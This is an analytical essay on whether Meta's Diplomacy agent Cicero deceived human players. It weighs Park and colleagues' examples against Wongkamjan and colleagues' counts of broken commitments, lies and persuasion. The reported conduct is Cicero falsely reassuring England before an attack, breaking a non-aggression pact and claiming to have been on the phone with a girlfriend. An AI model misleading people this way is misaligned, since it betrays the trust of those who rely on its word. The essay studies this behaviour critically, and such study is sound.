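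Park and colleagues' main example is game 438141, in which Cicero played France against human opponents. Cicero and Germany planned an invasion of the North Sea, which borders England. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone moved in there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero went on to win with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues call the betrayal premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero had already planned it with Germany when it made the promise to England.

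They also give simpler cases. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. After Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

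The journal *Patterns* published the paper in May 2024, and Meta did not contest the examples. *AI systems are already deceiving us — and that's a problem, experts warn* (Ahmed, 2024) quotes a statement to Agence France-Presse in which Meta called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. The statement responds to fears about deceptive AI elsewhere, but does not establish whether the team had described Cicero accurately.

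The examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Park and colleagues did not count the promises Cicero kept or compare Cicero with the people in the same games, so "largely honest" could still be true. Meta used a "truthful" subset of the data only for the model that labelled messages with moves, not for the one that wrote them, although Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on that subset.

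### Could Cicero have changed its mind?

The argument about game 438141 assumes that Cicero carried its plan with Germany into its conversation with England, as a person would have. But Cicero recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it may have planned to support England when it wrote to England and to attack when it next wrote to Germany. This is more plausible because separate machines handled its conversations independently, according to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues. If two moves had nearly the same expected value, the machines writing to England and Germany might even have had different plans at the same moment.

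There are other possible explanations. The promise to England was conditional, but an intent is a list of orders and cannot contain an "if", so the language model may have added the condition itself. If the promise concerned a later turn, it rested on a prediction of human play, not on a plan of Cicero's. Or the message may have contradicted the plan and the filters failed to catch it. These explanations are inferred from the design, and the messages alone don't show which is right.

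*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to another message, in which Cicero tells Germany that England thinks it has France's support. The language model could have produced this apparent admission even if Cicero had never planned to fool anyone. It could see all of Cicero's conversations when it wrote to Germany, including the promise to England. It had also learned from human players, who presumably write such things to one ally after fooling another.

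The word "premeditated" is therefore hard to justify. To build a fake alliance on purpose, Cicero would have had to choose a message for its effect on the relationship and remember the plan until the attack, and it could do neither. It also had not learned from experience that lying wins games, because its self-play contained no dialogue.

However, one part of the design, the filter that removed messages likely to lower Cicero's score, did favour misleading messages. Suppose that Cicero plans to attack England and has eight candidate messages. Five are friendly or vague and give it an expected score of 0.22, while three hint at the attack and give it 0.20. The filter acted when the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, so it would remove the three hints. A false reassurance would pass this filter as easily as a true one. A separate filter, which checked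 messages against Cicero's plan, was supposed to catch false reassurances but missed some contradictions. The team limited the score filter's effect by setting it to act on roughly 15% of messages, but it acted when the choice of message mattered most to the score.

The LessWrong post accepts that Cicero could technically have changed its plan between messages, but rejects this as a defence, arguing that an intention that flips every few seconds is hardly an intention. It compares two people who agree to share a flat. One has already signed for another place and hides it, and the other later gets a job in a different town. The second has honestly changed plans, but we would still expect them to say so promptly, which Cicero did not have to do.

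This is a good objection to calling Cicero a trustworthy ally. The post is less convincing when it argues that, since Cicero was built to win and did win, its mix of honesty and deception must be close to the best. The team chose how honest Cicero's messages should be, and the planner never tried alternatives.

The other examples from Park and colleagues are of a different kind. Cicero's attack on Russia broke an agreement, but its design allowed that. It is more doubtful whether the explanation it gave Russia was the real reason. Cicero's planner may well have predicted a Russian attack, but the language model probably just wrote what a human player would say after a stab.

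Cicero had no girlfriend, and no change of plan could have made the statement true. The team knew that the language model chatted about personal lives, earlier games and trouble with the website, as people in the archive often do. To reduce such talk, the researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases. This filter removed ten messages from a sample of 1,330 raw messages, but it evidently missed the one about the girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human. That is possible, but the planner dealt only with moves on the board and could not have invented a girlfriend for that purpose. The team did not hide the incident, since Park and colleagues credit the example to Dinan.

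### Counting lies and broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero and human players misled each other. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league, and a game took about three hours. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. People filled 69 seats, for a total of just over 200 hours of human play. The players and programs exchanged 27,665 messages.

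Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew that they would face a bot. They guessed which opponents were bots, and the researchers scored the guesses on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false accusations. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. Even first-time players reached 0.77, so Cicero's ability to pass as human in 2022 depended a good deal on nobody looking for a bot.

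People marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. They also entered the orders they were planning before the talking began. For Cicero, the researchers logged its intents instead. They then trained a program to extract moves from messages, using 8,878 passages from earlier games that annotators had labelled by hand. This allowed them to define two events:

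- A player breaks a commitment by saying they will make a move and then leaving it out of their final orders.
- A player persuades another by suggesting a move that was not in the other's initial plan but is in their final orders.

The researchers took the idea of broken commitments from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a 2022 paper on Diplomacy programs that negotiated binding contracts.

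| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate per message | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. People did break more commitments per message, but Cicero wrote more messages, and many of them may not have promised anything. The second and third rows of the table cover the same pairs of opponents. In those rows, people broke 63 commitments to Cicero and Cicero broke 53 to people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone playing against Cicero could expect it to break about as many promises to them as they broke to it.

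The counts are also rough. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts confirmed only 20 of the 39 broken commitments that the program flagged, and found eight that it missed. The program often misread conditional promises, and it could not detect false offers of alliance that mentioned no particular move.

The researchers count a broken commitment as deception even if the sender was not lying when they made it and changed plans later, since the recipient may still have relied on it. This is the kind of deception that Cicero's design allowed. The researchers could not ask Cicero which of its messages were lies, so the study does not measure how often it lied.

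There is such a measure for people, who marked 318 of their messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. They lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people, so they lied to Cicero between two and three times as often. The researchers' own figures, 3.7% and 0.6%, show a sixfold gap because they are shares of all the messages people sent, and people wrote to Cicero more often. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. If so, the lack of vengefulness that Goff admired made Cicero a safer target for lies.

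People also changed their minds. In one game, France told Germany that it would keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent and identified 16 as lies. The senders had marked 75 as lies, and only three messages were on both lists. The "honest when sent" defence evidently applies to a lot of human play too.

Players judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying. Recipients spotted five of the 45 lies that people told each other, and 157 of their 162 accusations were against messages that the sender had not marked as a lie. Cicero's contradictions may have looked like lies, or players may have distrusted a bot.

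### Who persuaded whom

Both people and Cicero attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. People's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. The detection program was better at identifying persuasion than broken promises, and about four in five of the cases it flagged as persuasion were correct.

Some of the gap may exist because Cicero proposed moves that the recipient was already reasonably likely to make. If the recipient had planned the move anyway, the suggestion might help the two players coordinate, but it would not count as persuasion. Players who had identified Cicero may also have ignored good advice because of its source. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of weak arguments.

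The players' survey answers were less favorable to Cicero than Meta's claim that people often preferred working with it. Of 42 responses, about 52% disagreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs and 14% agreed. About 17% agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, compared with 45% for human players. These players had ten minutes per turn and were asked to look for lies, so they probably noticed faults that a blitz player would have missed.

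People also rarely persuaded Cicero, succeeding in only 8.6% of their attempts. This fits a planner that discounted suggestions when another move was worth more. Discounting them protected Cicero from bad advice but may have made it a less responsive partner.

### Strategy or talk

Despite all this, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally strong. A fairer comparison is between people and Cicero playing the same power. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people 1.0, and smallest for Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9.

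So Cicero beat people who were better at persuading each other, and the researchers conclude that it won mainly through strategy. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the University of Southern California, had suspected this in 2022. According to USC ICT, he called the work impressive but questioned how much the dialogue had contributed, since experts had found about 10% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the position on the board. That figure was for messages before filtering, so the ones players saw were probably more consistent.

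Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the question directly in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, but they had no clear advantage over random ones, adding only 0.2 centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

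Talk may still help against people, because they react to messages more than Cicero does. Dialogue did raise Cicero's average score, from 13.7% to 32.0%, in Meta's simulations against six programs that imitated human players. But the score was slightly higher, 35.5%, when Meta removed the intents and all the filters, because the imitators responded mainly to the number of messages. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how much good dialogue helps against people.

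Diplodocus, an earlier Meta agent, played at expert level in the version of Diplomacy without talking. But in simulated games where the other players talked, it averaged only 11.3%, less than an even share. Meta also calculated the orders that Diplodocus would have given in Cicero's league games. Those orders would have produced 1.6 coordinated supported moves per game, compared with Cicero's 2.6.

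Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study, was harsher in an interview with Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, calling what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. The study's figures don't support so strong a statement, since Cicero broke few of the specific commitments it made. May also said that Cicero struggles to be convincing or duplicitous, which is nearly the opposite of calling it an expert liar. Park and colleagues had picked out striking deceptions, while May was describing more than 20,000 messages, most of them unremarkable.

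The most direct test would be to have Cicero play people with and without its normal dialogue. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which Cicero could send only messages about moves. If it still won as often, that would mean its friendly conversation contributes little to its success. But these players would know they were facing a bot, and they may be less open to its charm than the people in Meta's league.
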